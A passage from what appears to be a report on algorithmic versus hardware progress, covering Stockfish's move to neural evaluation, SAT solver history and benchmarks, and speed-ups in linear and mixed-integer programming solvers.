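Even with partial updating, the network was slower than the handcrafted formula. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about half as many positions a second. Older versions of Stockfish gained about 130 Elo points from each doubling of time in fast games, so halving the speed should have lowered its rating by roughly that much. The new version was still about 90 points stronger. If both versions had examined the same number of positions, its lead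 would have been more than 200 points.

From the starting position, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, searched about as selectively as the last handcrafted version. It examined 41.4 million positions to reach a depth of 30 plies, and the handcrafted version examined 40.6 million. Because Stockfish 12 was slower, it would search two or three plies less deeply in the same time. This comparison uses only one position, but it suggests that the network's gain came from more accurate scores.

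Endgame databases list the correct result for every position with six or fewer pieces. Adding them to Stockfish versions 7 to 11 gained about 16 points, but the gain fell to 7 points with version 12 and 3 with version 15. The neural versions seem to have benefited less because they already evaluated endgames more accurately.

### What the first networks learned from

Developers train a network on positions that each have a target score. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the training data as millions of positions evaluated by searches of moderate depth. The early target scores came from Stockfish's own searches, which at first used the handcrafted evaluation.

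For example, the handcrafted formula might give White a small advantage in a position where a search finds that White loses a bishop four moves later. The network is trained to predict the search result from the position alone. It could therefore become more accurate than the formula that helped produce its training data.

The developers at first used the static evaluation of the position at the end of the search's main line as the training target, but on 10 August 2020 they adopted a network trained on the score that the search itself returned, as NextChessMove records. In both cases, the early networks drew on years of handcrafted work and the computing behind it. The case is therefore an awkward example for either side of the argument about Sutton's essay, because the learned evaluation beat the engineered one, which had supplied much of the training material.

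Later networks relied on another source of training data, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's network is much larger than Stockfish's and learns from self-play. By January 2026, Stockfish's developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, according to the Stockfish 18 release notes.

### From the merge to the removal

The developers merged the network into Stockfish on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast games on a single core, it beat the handcrafted evaluation by 92.8 Elo points, with a margin of error of about two. In 40,000 games with eight cores and twice the time, it won by 89.5. The commit message, reproduced in *Stockfish* (2020), also reports that the code changes weakened the handcrafted mode by only one to three points.

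For almost three years, Stockfish could use both evaluations in a single game. On the day of the merge, a developer proposed using the slower network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. If one side is a queen ahead, a fast and crude score is usually good enough. The change made the engine up to 10% faster and added about 20 points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki article. Three days later, another developer changed the rule to use the network more often when many pawns were on the board. A later change also used the network more in fortresses, which are positions where the side with more material can't make progress. The handcrafted score was too optimistic in these positions.

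The tournament in *Useful data* shows how the pace of improvement changed. Stockfish's developers played every release from 7 to 15 at five seconds per side, plus a small increment, and repeated the tournament with three sets of openings. The ranges below cover all three.

| Releases | Period | Evaluation | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | January 2016 to January 2020 | handcrafted | 207–242 | 51–60 |
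| 11 to 12 | January to September 2020 | handcrafted replaced by hybrid | 174–217 | – |
| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | hybrid, mostly neural | 174–222 | 107–136 |

A single release brought nearly as much improvement as the previous four years, and progress afterwards was about twice as fast as before. Search also improved in both periods, so the network did not produce all of the gain. But the project used the same testing method throughout, and the slowdown before 2020 ended when the developers changed the evaluation.

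Stockfish's developers did little further work on the old formula, which their message in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* describes as "in frozen form" since the first neural release. By the time of that message, it scored only positions that were nearly decided but still took up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Three tests of 100,000 games each showed that deleting it would lower Stockfish's rating by about two points. The developers thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind but no longer worth maintaining. They had removed it by 13 July 2023, when NextChessMove recorded a clean-up of the remaining code.

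The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. A second, smaller network took over the job of scoring easily decided positions quickly.

### Slope or level

If the handcrafted evaluation gained less from added computing than the network did, it should fall further behind as computing increases. The two matches from August 2020 are a useful test of this, because both versions used the same search and the longer match gave them about 16 times as much computing. The network led by about 90 points in both matches, which suggests that it made Stockfish stronger without changing how much the program gained from more computing.

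But 61% of games in the longer match were draws, against 45% in the fast match, and draws narrow the rating gap between engines. Fishtest plays each opening twice with the colours reversed, so testers can also compare how many of these pairs each engine won. By this measure, the network's advantage grew from 3.6 pairs won for each one lost in the fast match to 5.9 in the longer match.

Converting the lead into computing power gives a similar answer. A doubling was worth 130 points in fast games but only about 73 near the level of the longer match. The handcrafted version would have needed around 1.6 times as much computing to catch up in the fast match and 2.3 times as much in the longer one. These figures are rough because the value of a doubling comes from separate tests with other versions.

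The same effect appears between two neural releases. Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by about 165 rating points in both fast and slow games with unbalanced openings. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long in fast games and 16 times as long in slow ones. The rating gap can therefore stay the same while the computing time needed to close it grows.

In the tournament of releases, however, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth more to version 11 (41 to 43 points) than to version 12 (32 to 38). But version 12 was already much stronger, and stronger engines gain less from extra time. Together, these tests show a clear difference in strength between the two evaluations and perhaps a small difference in how much they gained from extra time. They don't show that the handcrafted evaluation had stopped benefiting from faster computers.

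In a 2020 graph, Hippke compared Leela with Stockfish 8 over a much wider range of computing power. He described the two engines' curves as very similar in a 2021 comment under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Leela gained slightly more at high compute and did worse at low compute. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives one point on the graph, where Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 8 would match it with about half the computing power.

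The Leela comparison is weaker evidence about handcrafted evaluation than the Stockfish matches. Leela's search also differs from Stockfish's, so the test does not isolate the effect of evaluation. In addition, Leela's large network is designed for graphics processors. It runs poorly on an old desktop chip and may not fit into memory. Leela's curve may be steeper partly because this fixed burden matters less on faster machines.

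Competition results also suggest that Stockfish was still competitive with its handcrafted evaluation. Leela won a season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019, but a June 2020 version of Stockfish that still used the handcrafted evaluation beat Leela in the final that summer with 23 wins, 16 losses and 61 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The developers replaced that evaluation within weeks of this win. Stockfish and Leela ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match does not compare them at equal computing power.

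### Handcrafted engines since 2020

The old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network when the developers removed it, according to a passage from the Stockfish wiki quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had been about 90 points at the merge. Most of the difference accumulated while developers improved the networks and adapted the search to them, leaving the handcrafted formula frozen. The 250-point gap is therefore a poor guide to what another three years of handcrafting could have achieved.

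A hobby tournament from 2026 gives a rough idea of where such an engine would stand now. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a version labelled "Stockfish 13 (HCE)", for handcrafted evaluation, scored 59.6% over 2,000 very fast games against 50 engines, about 68 Elo points above its average opponent. It clearly lost to the strongest recent versions of Caissa and Lizard, two newer engines with neural evaluations, and easily beat older or less developed programs. With only 40 games per opponent, the individual results are unreliable. The average also depends on which engines the tester chose, and part of the score came from Stockfish's 2021 search rather than its handcrafted evaluation.

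The frozen evaluation is much further behind the current Stockfish. Releases 17, 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 points over the previous release. Adding these gains to the 250-point gap in 2023 would put it nearly 400 points behind, although adding up gains measured in matches between versions probably overstates the difference.

Other leading programmers also switched to neural evaluation. Komodo, then a handcrafted engine, lost two TCEC finals to Stockfish in 2018, and its successor KomodoDragon, which used a neural evaluation, lost another in 2022. No leading team kept developing a handcrafted evaluation with resources close to Fishtest's, so there is no data showing how much one could have improved after 2020.

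Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive TCEC title in the season that ended in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless by 59 points to 41. The Stockfish 19 release notes report a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18, and NextChessMove dates the release to 5 September 2026. Further improvements take a lot of testing to find. According to NextChessMove, one small search change in April 2026 needed 677,344 fast games to pass.

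Some human chess knowledge has also returned to the evaluation. When the developers deleted the handcrafted code, they noted that they had hoped to use it to find new inputs for the network, without success. But Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026) reports that PlentyChess, a rival engine, introduced the threat inputs first. People chose these inputs, as they once chose the terms for king safety and pawn structure, but training now sets the weights.

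## SAT solvers

In chess, a neural network replaced a hand-written formula, but the leading SAT solvers of 2026 still use an engineered search method from the 1990s. Their record therefore shows how much such a method can improve when no learned one replaces it.

A SAT solver either finds true and false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chips and software. For example, they write "this circuit can reach a forbidden state" as a formula, and if it has no solution, the circuit cannot reach that state.

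In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that SAT is NP-complete. If a method could solve every formula in time that grows only as a power of the formula's length, it would also give fast methods for many scheduling, planning and design problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

### From backtracking to clause learning

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. The DPLL method, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, avoids trying most of them. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true. If every part is false, the solver returns to its most recent guess that still has an untried value.

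Here is a formula with five variables:

- a or b or c
- not a or x or y
- not a or x or not y
- not a or not x or y
- not a or not x or not y

Suppose the solver guesses variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. It sets a, b and c to true, which doesn't force the value of any other variable. It then sets x to true. The fourth clause now forces y to be true, which makes the fifth clause fail. Setting x to false doesn't help, because the second clause then forces y to be true and the third clause fails.

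Only the guess for a is wrong, since the last four clauses rule out every combination of x and y once a is true. But DPLL changes its latest open guess, c, and runs into the same two dead ends. It then repeats all of this with b set to false. The solver hits eight dead ends before it tries a = false, which leads straight to a solution. With twenty irrelevant variables in place of b and c, it would hit about two million.

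Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) looks for the cause of each dead end. At the first dead end, the solver traces the failure of the fifth clause back through the fourth and finds that only a and x were involved. It adds the clause "not a or not x" to the formula and jumps back to the guess for a, skipping b and c. The new clause forces x to be false, which leads to a second dead end, caused by a alone. The solver records "not a" and never sets a to true again. It hits two dead ends in total, and would still hit only two if the formula had twenty irrelevant variables.

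A well-designed DPLL solver would detect that b and c stop mattering in a formula this small, but it could not do so in an industrial formula, where they would also appear in thousands of other clauses.

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of clause learning in their solver Grasp in 1996. Chaff, released in 2001, made clause learning much faster. It tracked only two entries in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them became false, and when guessing it gave priority to variables that had appeared in recent dead ends. Programmers later added ways to simplify the formula before and during the search, frequent restarts that keep the learned clauses, and rules for deleting learned clauses that seem useless.

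### What a faster computer can buy

Suppose a solver needs 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables, where c depends on the algorithm. A computer that is s times faster can take s times as many steps before the deadline, so the largest formula it can solve grows from n to n′:

2^(cn′) = s · 2^(cn), which gives n′ = n + log₂(s) / c

If c is 1, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables. A better algorithm that halves c doubles the number of variables on any computer. For example, if the old computer has time for 2³⁰ steps, the largest solvable formulas have these numbers of variables:

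| | Old computer | Computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm (c = 1) | 30 | 40 |
| New algorithm (c = 0.5) | 60 | 80 |

The faster computer lets the old algorithm handle ten more variables and the new one twenty more. In this model the slope, or gain per doubling of speed, is 1/c, so an algorithm with a lower c also gains more from better hardware. A joint gain therefore appears even if nobody tunes the new algorithm for the new computer.

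Solvers finish some industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables but fail on much smaller ones from cryptography, because a formula's structure often matters more than its size. Experimenters therefore count how many problems in a test set a solver finishes within a time limit. Doubling the solver's speed adds only the problems that would have taken between one and two times that limit, and there may be few of these if the problems vary enormously in difficulty.

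### Eight solvers on two computers

Fichte and colleagues ran their time-leap experiment on 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had a Xeon from 2019 running at 3 GHz. The Xeon's clock was about six times as fast, and a modern processor also does more work in each cycle.

| Solver | Method | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
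|---|---|---|---|
| satz (1998) | DPLL | 7 | 9 |
| sato (2000) | DPLL | 15 | 19 |
| Grasp (1996) | early CDCL | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | CDCL | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | CDCL | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | CDCL | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | CDCL | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | CDCL | 77 | 195 |

The two DPLL solvers gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements, while the three newest solvers each solved between 82 and 118 more problems. Except for Grasp, the results fit the model, in which a better algorithm gains more from the same computer.

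Different people wrote these programs, so some of the contrast could reflect programming skill. The team also tested solvers by Donald Knuth, who wrote all of them in the same plain style without optimizing for particular hardware. His CDCL solver went from 31 problems to 98, while his DPLL solver went from 6 to 4. But when the team first simplified the formulas with Knuth's preprocessor, the DPLL solver went from 4 problems to 45, so on the new computer it beat the CDCL solver on the old one. Backtracking search could therefore make use of faster hardware when the formulas were simplified first.

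The main comparison was between two teams of three, with Grasp, zChaff and siege as the old solvers and the last three in the table as the new ones. The average numbers of solved problems were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Upgrading both the hardware and the solvers lets them solve 138 more problems. Hardware alone adds 27 and software alone adds 41. The remaining 70, about half of the total, require both upgrades. Hardware's share of the progress is therefore 20% if we upgrade the computer first and 70% if we upgrade the solvers first. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, based on the 14-problem difference between the gains from software alone and hardware alone.

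Each team was also given a virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that matches whichever of the team's real solvers is fastest on each problem. The old team's virtual best solver solved 87 problems on the old computer and 124 on the new one, while the new team's solved 124 and 198. Of the total gain of 111 problems, 37 therefore came from hardware alone, 37 from software alone and 37 from the two together. The joint share is smaller here partly because the test set has only 200 problems, so the new team could hardly score any higher. A test set with more hard problems might have shown a larger joint gain.

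### Reasons to doubt the exact split

The team used a single test set, which other researchers had sampled from the 2009 and 2012 SAT competitions, and a different set could have produced a different split. The 512-megabyte memory cap is probably a smaller problem. The team tried a gigabyte for some solvers and saw very little difference, though the cap could still affect results on larger formulas.

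MapleSat won the 2019 competition and was the best solver on the new computer, where it solved 195 problems to 178 for MiniSat, a solver from 2008. On the old computer, however, MapleSat solved only 77 problems to MiniSat's 84. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that the causes were MapleSat's advanced data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. Some recent progress therefore seems to come from adapting solvers to modern computers, much as Christiano suspected in chess, but not all of it does, since Glucose solved 22 more problems than MiniSat on the 1999 computer.

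Grasp is a more serious problem. Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, and Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, found that some were wrong. On one problem, zChaff reported a solution within a tenth of a second, before making any guesses, although every other solver except Grasp proved that none existed. Biere and colleagues counted nine conflicting answers from the old solvers on the new computer, and seven from the new solvers on an old computer with a Sparc processor. They could not cross-check the problems that only zChaff claimed to solve. They called the experiment "bogus" and argued that correcting the errors would make the new software look much better. They also reported that Fichte and colleagues had promised to deal with the errors in an extended version.

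Grasp's score may have barely changed because a program that stops early with a wrong answer will do so on any computer. Its score is also suspiciously high. Grasp beat zChaff on both computers in the time-leap experiment, but Biere and colleagues got the opposite result in a separate test on 300 problems from 2011, with a longer time limit. There, a later, patched version of Grasp solved 35 problems, while Chaff solved 103.

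Without Grasp, the old solvers solve an average of 42.5 problems on the old computer and 82 on the new one. Hardware alone adds about 40 problems, software alone 51 and the combination 58. Software still adds more than hardware, and the joint gain is still the largest part, but hardware appears to help the old solvers more than it did in the original averages. The remaining scores may also include errors.

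### Three decades of winners on one machine

In 2019 Marques-Silva argued in an invited talk that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades, and Sakallah made the same claim at a seminar in 2023. The two had introduced clause learning, so this version of the claim that progress stalled comes from inside the field.

Biere and colleagues built *The SAT Museum* to test it. They collected competition winners going back to 1992, along with historically important solvers such as Grasp, and ran them all on the same type of computer from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per problem and up to 127 gigabytes of memory. Old source code had often vanished from the web, so the team asked its authors to search their old computers. The patches needed to compile the programs and fix their bugs came to almost 10,000 lines, according to a talk by the same team, Biere,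 Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, which also gives the full results. Here are six of the solvers on four sets of problems:

| Solver | 2002 set (100 problems) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 71 | 213 | 201 | 156 |
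| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 80 | 245 | 284 | 223 |

On the 2022 problems, the 2021 winner solved six times as many as Chaff and about 50% more than MiniSat. Solvers usually improved slowly from year to year, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came in 2005, when a solver that combined MiniSat with a new program for simplifying formulas won the competition by a wide margin. It solved 148 of the 2022 problems, while the better of the two 2003 solvers in the test solved 77. Biere and colleagues attribute a later jump to several techniques, including local search, which starts from a complete assignment and repairs it by changing one variable at a time.

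Tuning does not seem to explain most of the progress, although programmers tune each solver on problems from past competitions, which could bias the results towards newer solvers. If it did, Kissat-MAB's lead over MiniSat should be smaller on problems that nobody had seen when Kissat-MAB was written. Its lead was 13 percentage points on the 2002 set and 17 on the 2011 set, which its programmers could have used, compared with 24 on the 2022 set and 21 on the 2023 set, which they could not have used.

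Newer problems may favour newer solvers for another reason. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* requires each team in the main track to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of which must be neither too hard nor so easy that MiniSat can solve them within a minute. This leaves out many problems on which MiniSat would do well. Teams can also submit problems that suit their own techniques. On the 2023 set, CaDiCaL from 2019 beat the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the 2023 winner came only fourth on the 2022 set. In their talk, Biere and colleagues asked whether problems submitted by competitors had caused a large bias. They also acknowledged that they organise or enter the competitions and benefit if newer solvers look better. But the older solvers also lost on the 2002 and 2011 sets, so biased selection in recent years can't explain all the improvement.

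Many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly changed versions of one formula, and these provide the best evidence for the sceptics. In 2021 Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested competition-winning solvers from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. Biere and colleagues cite this result but also point to their own work on finding variables that have the same value in every solution, where CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Bruno Dutertre found that newer solvers beat MiniSat on problems from hardware and software verification, although they ranked differently there than in the competition.

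Whether Sakallah and Marques-Silva are right also depends on what "breakthrough" means. Their claim is defensible if it means a new method on the scale of clause learning, because the winners since then have all been refinements of CDCL. But if a large improvement in performance counts, they are wrong about the competition problems, since even after 2008 the best solver's score on the 2022 set rose by about seven problems a year on fixed hardware.

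Every solver in the museum ran on a modern machine, so the measured progress combines software gain and joint gain, in the time-leap experiment's terms. The same solvers might show less progress on a computer from 1999, as the comparison between MiniSat and MapleSat suggests.

### Language models as solver programmers

By 2025 some researchers had begun to use language models to rewrite the solvers' code. AutoSAT, by Sun and co-authors, uses a language model to write new versions of a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat Kissat, a much stronger solver, on only four.

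*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a more ambitious system from the chip maker NVIDIA that lets agents edit whole solvers. One language model plans a change and another writes the code, then the system checks the new solver's answers and runs it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition. SATLUTION started with five solvers from that competition and went through 70 rounds. After about 50 rounds, its evolved solver overtook the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems.

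The team then tested its solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344, against 334 for the official winner and 331 for the runner-up. The best solver's lead of 13 problems is comparable to two good years in the museum's record. The team ran all five solvers on its own computers, where the official entries did slightly better than in the competition (327 and 321). The researchers don't make clear whether they chose their three solvers before or after seeing the 2025 scores, and choosing afterwards would make the result look better than it should.

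SATLUTION depended heavily on human work. It began with solvers that people had refined for decades, and its agents consistently did worse without an initial set of human-written rules. It also depended on hardware during development. Testing one version on 400 problems could take a single processor core 23 days at the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The team had 800 computers. The finished product is still a conventional SAT solver, with no neural network making its decisions, so under this report's definitions it is an engineered system that language models helped to improve.

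### The 2026 competition

The 2026 winners were also CDCL solvers. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winning scores:

| Track | Cores | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The main track's winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries. If two variables are interchangeable, for example, Satsuma adds clauses that stop the solver from exploring both versions of the same dead end. Mallob won the other two tracks using Satsuma and many copies of Kissat that share learned clauses, though it was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that Armin Biere, who leads Kissat's development,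 received an award because so many winners had built on his code.

Since the winners in all three tracks used much of the same software, the table roughly shows how much today's solvers gain from more hardware, provided the tracks used the same problems. The parallel winner had 6.4 times as much total processor time per problem as the main winner and solved 24 more problems, or about nine per doubling. The cloud version had five times as much processor time as the parallel winner and solved only one more problem, but it had a fifth of the time to answer, so the extra cores mostly made it faster. Software still made a large difference, since the runner-up in the parallel track solved 282 problems, 18 fewer than Mallob on the same number of cores.

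## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

A mathematical programming solver looks for the best solution to a problem, such as the cheapest delivery plan or the most profitable mix of products, rather than any solution, as a SAT solver does. Companies pay for these solvers, so vendors have measured and advertised their speed for decades. People often cite one of those measurements as evidence that software improves faster than hardware.

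### A problem with two variables

Suppose a factory makes x batches of red paint and y batches of blue paint a day. A red batch earns $5,000 and a blue one $4,000, so the profit in thousands of dollars is 5x + 4y. There are two limits:

- pigment: 6x + 4y ≤ 24
- labour: x + 2y ≤ 6

If the factory can make fractions of a batch, this is a linear program (LP), because the profit and the limits are all straight-line formulas. On a graph, the limits enclose an area with four corners, and the highest profit is always at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it stops at x = 3 and y = 1.5, with a profit of 21. Barrier methods, or interior-point methods, move through the inside of the area instead.

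If some variables must be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Rounding the LP solution doesn't solve it. Three red batches and two blue need too much pigment, and three red and one blue earn only 19. The best plan is four red and no blue, which earns 20.

Branch-and-bound finds this plan by splitting the problem wherever the LP solution is fractional. If y is at least 2, the best profit is 18. If y is at most 1, the LP solution is x = 3⅓ and y = 1, with a profit of 20.67, so the solver splits again. With x at most 3 the best profit is 19, and with x at least 4 it is 20. No remaining branch can beat 20, which proves that the plan is optimal. This took five LPs, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

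A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Adding an eighth of the pigment limit to a quarter of the labour limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum must be too, so x + y ≤ 4. With this limit added, the first LP gives x = 4 and y = 0, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

Presolve simplifies a problem before the main search. For example, if two limits already imply that x is at most 4 and y at most 3, presolve would delete a third limit such as x + y ≤ 10.

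Presolve can also let a solver finish a search that would otherwise never end. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives an example that amounts to maximising x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both variables are whole numbers, possibly negative. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 to get x + y ≤ ½, then rounds the limit down to 0 because x + y must be a whole number. Without this step, branch-and-bound keeps finding new fractional solutions where x + y = ½, as one variable rises and the other falls. A customer's model with 51 variables had this problem, and the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million branches. A faster computer would not have helped, because the branching would never have ended.

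### Where the 82 years came from

In a 2010 report, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited an example from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician at the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB). The online discussion *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* quotes the passage. A production planning model "would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988" with the computers and LP algorithms of the day, but took about a minute in 2003. The report attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold improvement to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. The New York Times repeated the figures, and insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) passed them on.

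Robert Bixby, who created the solver CPLEX and later co-founded its rival Gurobi, describes the test behind the claim in his slides. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, then a recent processor, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, so the software had become about 43,500 times faster. Nobody ran the model on a 1988 computer. The famous figure of 82 years appears to be the 29.8 days multiplied by an assumed hardware speedup of 1,000.

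The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, so an ordinary computer of 1988 probably couldn't have held it. According to Koch and colleagues, in 1999 the largest LP that Bixby's team could fit on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory had about 1.7 million variables.

The software factor was measured, but on only one model. It is striking because, as Bixby notes, the algorithm was still Dantzig's simplex method. ZIB's (2009) slides for an optimisation course describe another model, a next-day planning application. Its LP took more than 40 hours to solve with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. If all three ran on the same machine, software made solving this model at least 200 times faster, and nearly all of the gain came in the first six years. Results from single models show that large gains are possible, but they don't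 establish how large a typical gain is.

### Averages over many models

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives a fairer figure, averaged over a large set of LPs. Between 1988 and 2004, software improvements made solving them about 3,300 times faster, and hardware improvements about 1,600 times faster. Software still contributed more, but by a factor of about two instead of 43. In the mid-1980s, people in the field had thought that the simplex method was mature and that only faster machines would bring further gains.

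MILP software stalled for a long time. Bixby writes that the branching methods in commercial solvers stayed largely unchanged from the 1970s until the late 1990s, and that the solvers got faster "only because machines got faster and LP algorithms improved". Over that period, mathematicians kept publishing ideas for cutting planes and presolve, and some modified commercial solvers to show that their ideas worked. In 1998 the CPLEX team systematically added as many of these ideas as it could, and that version was more than ten times faster than the one before. The stall came from neglect, so it didn't show that the method had reached its limit.

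Bixby also ran every version of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines. He multiplied the average speedups between consecutive versions and got a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. But Lodi compared the first and last versions directly and found an average speedup of only 68 times. Both comparisons seem to have used the same collection of problems and the same time limit of 30,000 seconds.

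The time limit probably explains much of the difference. If the 1991 version would have needed a year to solve a problem, a direct comparison includes only 30,000 seconds of that time, which understates the gain. Bixby's chain left out problems that neither of two neighbouring versions could solve, so each step used a different set of problems, and the product of the steps' speed-ups is not the speed-up on any particular set. The share of problems solved is easier to interpret. On the same hardware, the 1991 version solved 15% of 1,852 problems within the limit and the 2007 version solved 67%.

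Koch and colleagues summarise these CPLEX studies:

| Versions compared | Type | Problems | Average software speed-up | Speed-up on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 and 2001 | LP | 677 | 2.3 | over 20 |
| 1997 and 2002 | MILP | 758 | 12 | 528 |
| 2002 and 2012 | MILP | 2,928 | 4.7 | up to 79 |
| 1991 and 2007 | MILP | 1,734 | 68 | – |

For LP, "hard" means more than 500,000 constraints. For MILP, it means problems that were difficult for the older version. Selecting problems this way exaggerates the gain somewhat, because a solver can be slow on a problem through an unlucky choice of branches, and another version is then likely to do better on it even if it is no better overall.

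Bixby also made a time-leap comparison, between current MILP software on a 1991 machine and 1991 software on a current machine. In 2015 he said the new software on the old machine would be about 400 times faster, and he lowered this to 300 in a later version of the same slides (Bixby, 2017). Unlike the SAT experiment, this seems to be a calculation from his multiplied speed-ups, so it has the same weakness as they do.

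### The solvers of 2001 and 2020

For their own study, Koch and colleagues tested solvers from several companies. Their old "virtual best solver" took the fastest result on each problem from CPLEX, Xpress and, for LP only, MOSEK, in versions from 2000 to 2003. The new one used versions from 2017 to 2020 and added Gurobi and, for LP only, COPT. They ran both on a modern eight-core desktop with a 24-hour time limit.

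To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran the barrier method from CPLEX 7, released in 2000, on 33 LPs on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the new computer. The new computer was 21 times faster on average, with a range of 16 to 47. In a second test, they used a simplex code specialised for network problems. The code had hardly changed between 2000 and 2019. According to their slides, it averaged 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 seconds on the new computer, again a factor of about 20. When other programs kept the remaining cores busy, the time on the new computer rose to 121 seconds, which roughly halved the hardware gain.

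The software comparison used the problems that both virtual solvers could finish:

| | Problems both solved | Software speed-up | Hardware speed-up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 56 of 60 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| MILP | 105 of 339 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Some of the factor of 50 came from hardware and software together. The new solvers could use all eight cores, while the old MILP solvers could use only one. The hardware tests also used a single core, so any benefit from the other seven counts as a software improvement.

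The modest factor for LP fits Bixby's 2012 statement that standard LP algorithms had barely improved since 2004. In many cases, no individual algorithm had become faster, but users had a better choice of algorithms. The old LP solvers also had no obvious limit on what they could solve, since with enough time and memory they solved every test problem that the new ones could.

By contrast, 149 of the 240 MILP problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard public collection, remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer. (One passage gives 156, but the paper's figure of 62% matches 149.) The new solvers solved these problems in an average of 104 seconds. A somewhat faster computer would not have helped the old solvers much. They took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a twelvefold increase in computing time added about four problems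 per doubling.

### Why some problems gain more than others

The gains were uneven, as two MILPs from the study show. The times are for an old solver on the Pentium III and a new solver on the modern computer.

| Problem | Branches, old | Branches, new | Time, old | Time, new | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 57 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 32 hours | 2.7 seconds | 43,725 |

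If hardware contributed a factor of 20 to each speedup, software made solving mas76 about three times faster and solving neos1171737 about 2,200 times faster. The new solver still had to search a large tree for mas76, but it solved neos1171737 without branching, much as the single cutting plane did in the paint example.

Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for a MILP. At first no solver can solve it, and the breakthrough almost always comes from a better algorithm. Improvements in hardware and software then both reduce the solving time, until the problem counts as easy. After that, better algorithms can save little more time, and most further gains come from hardware.

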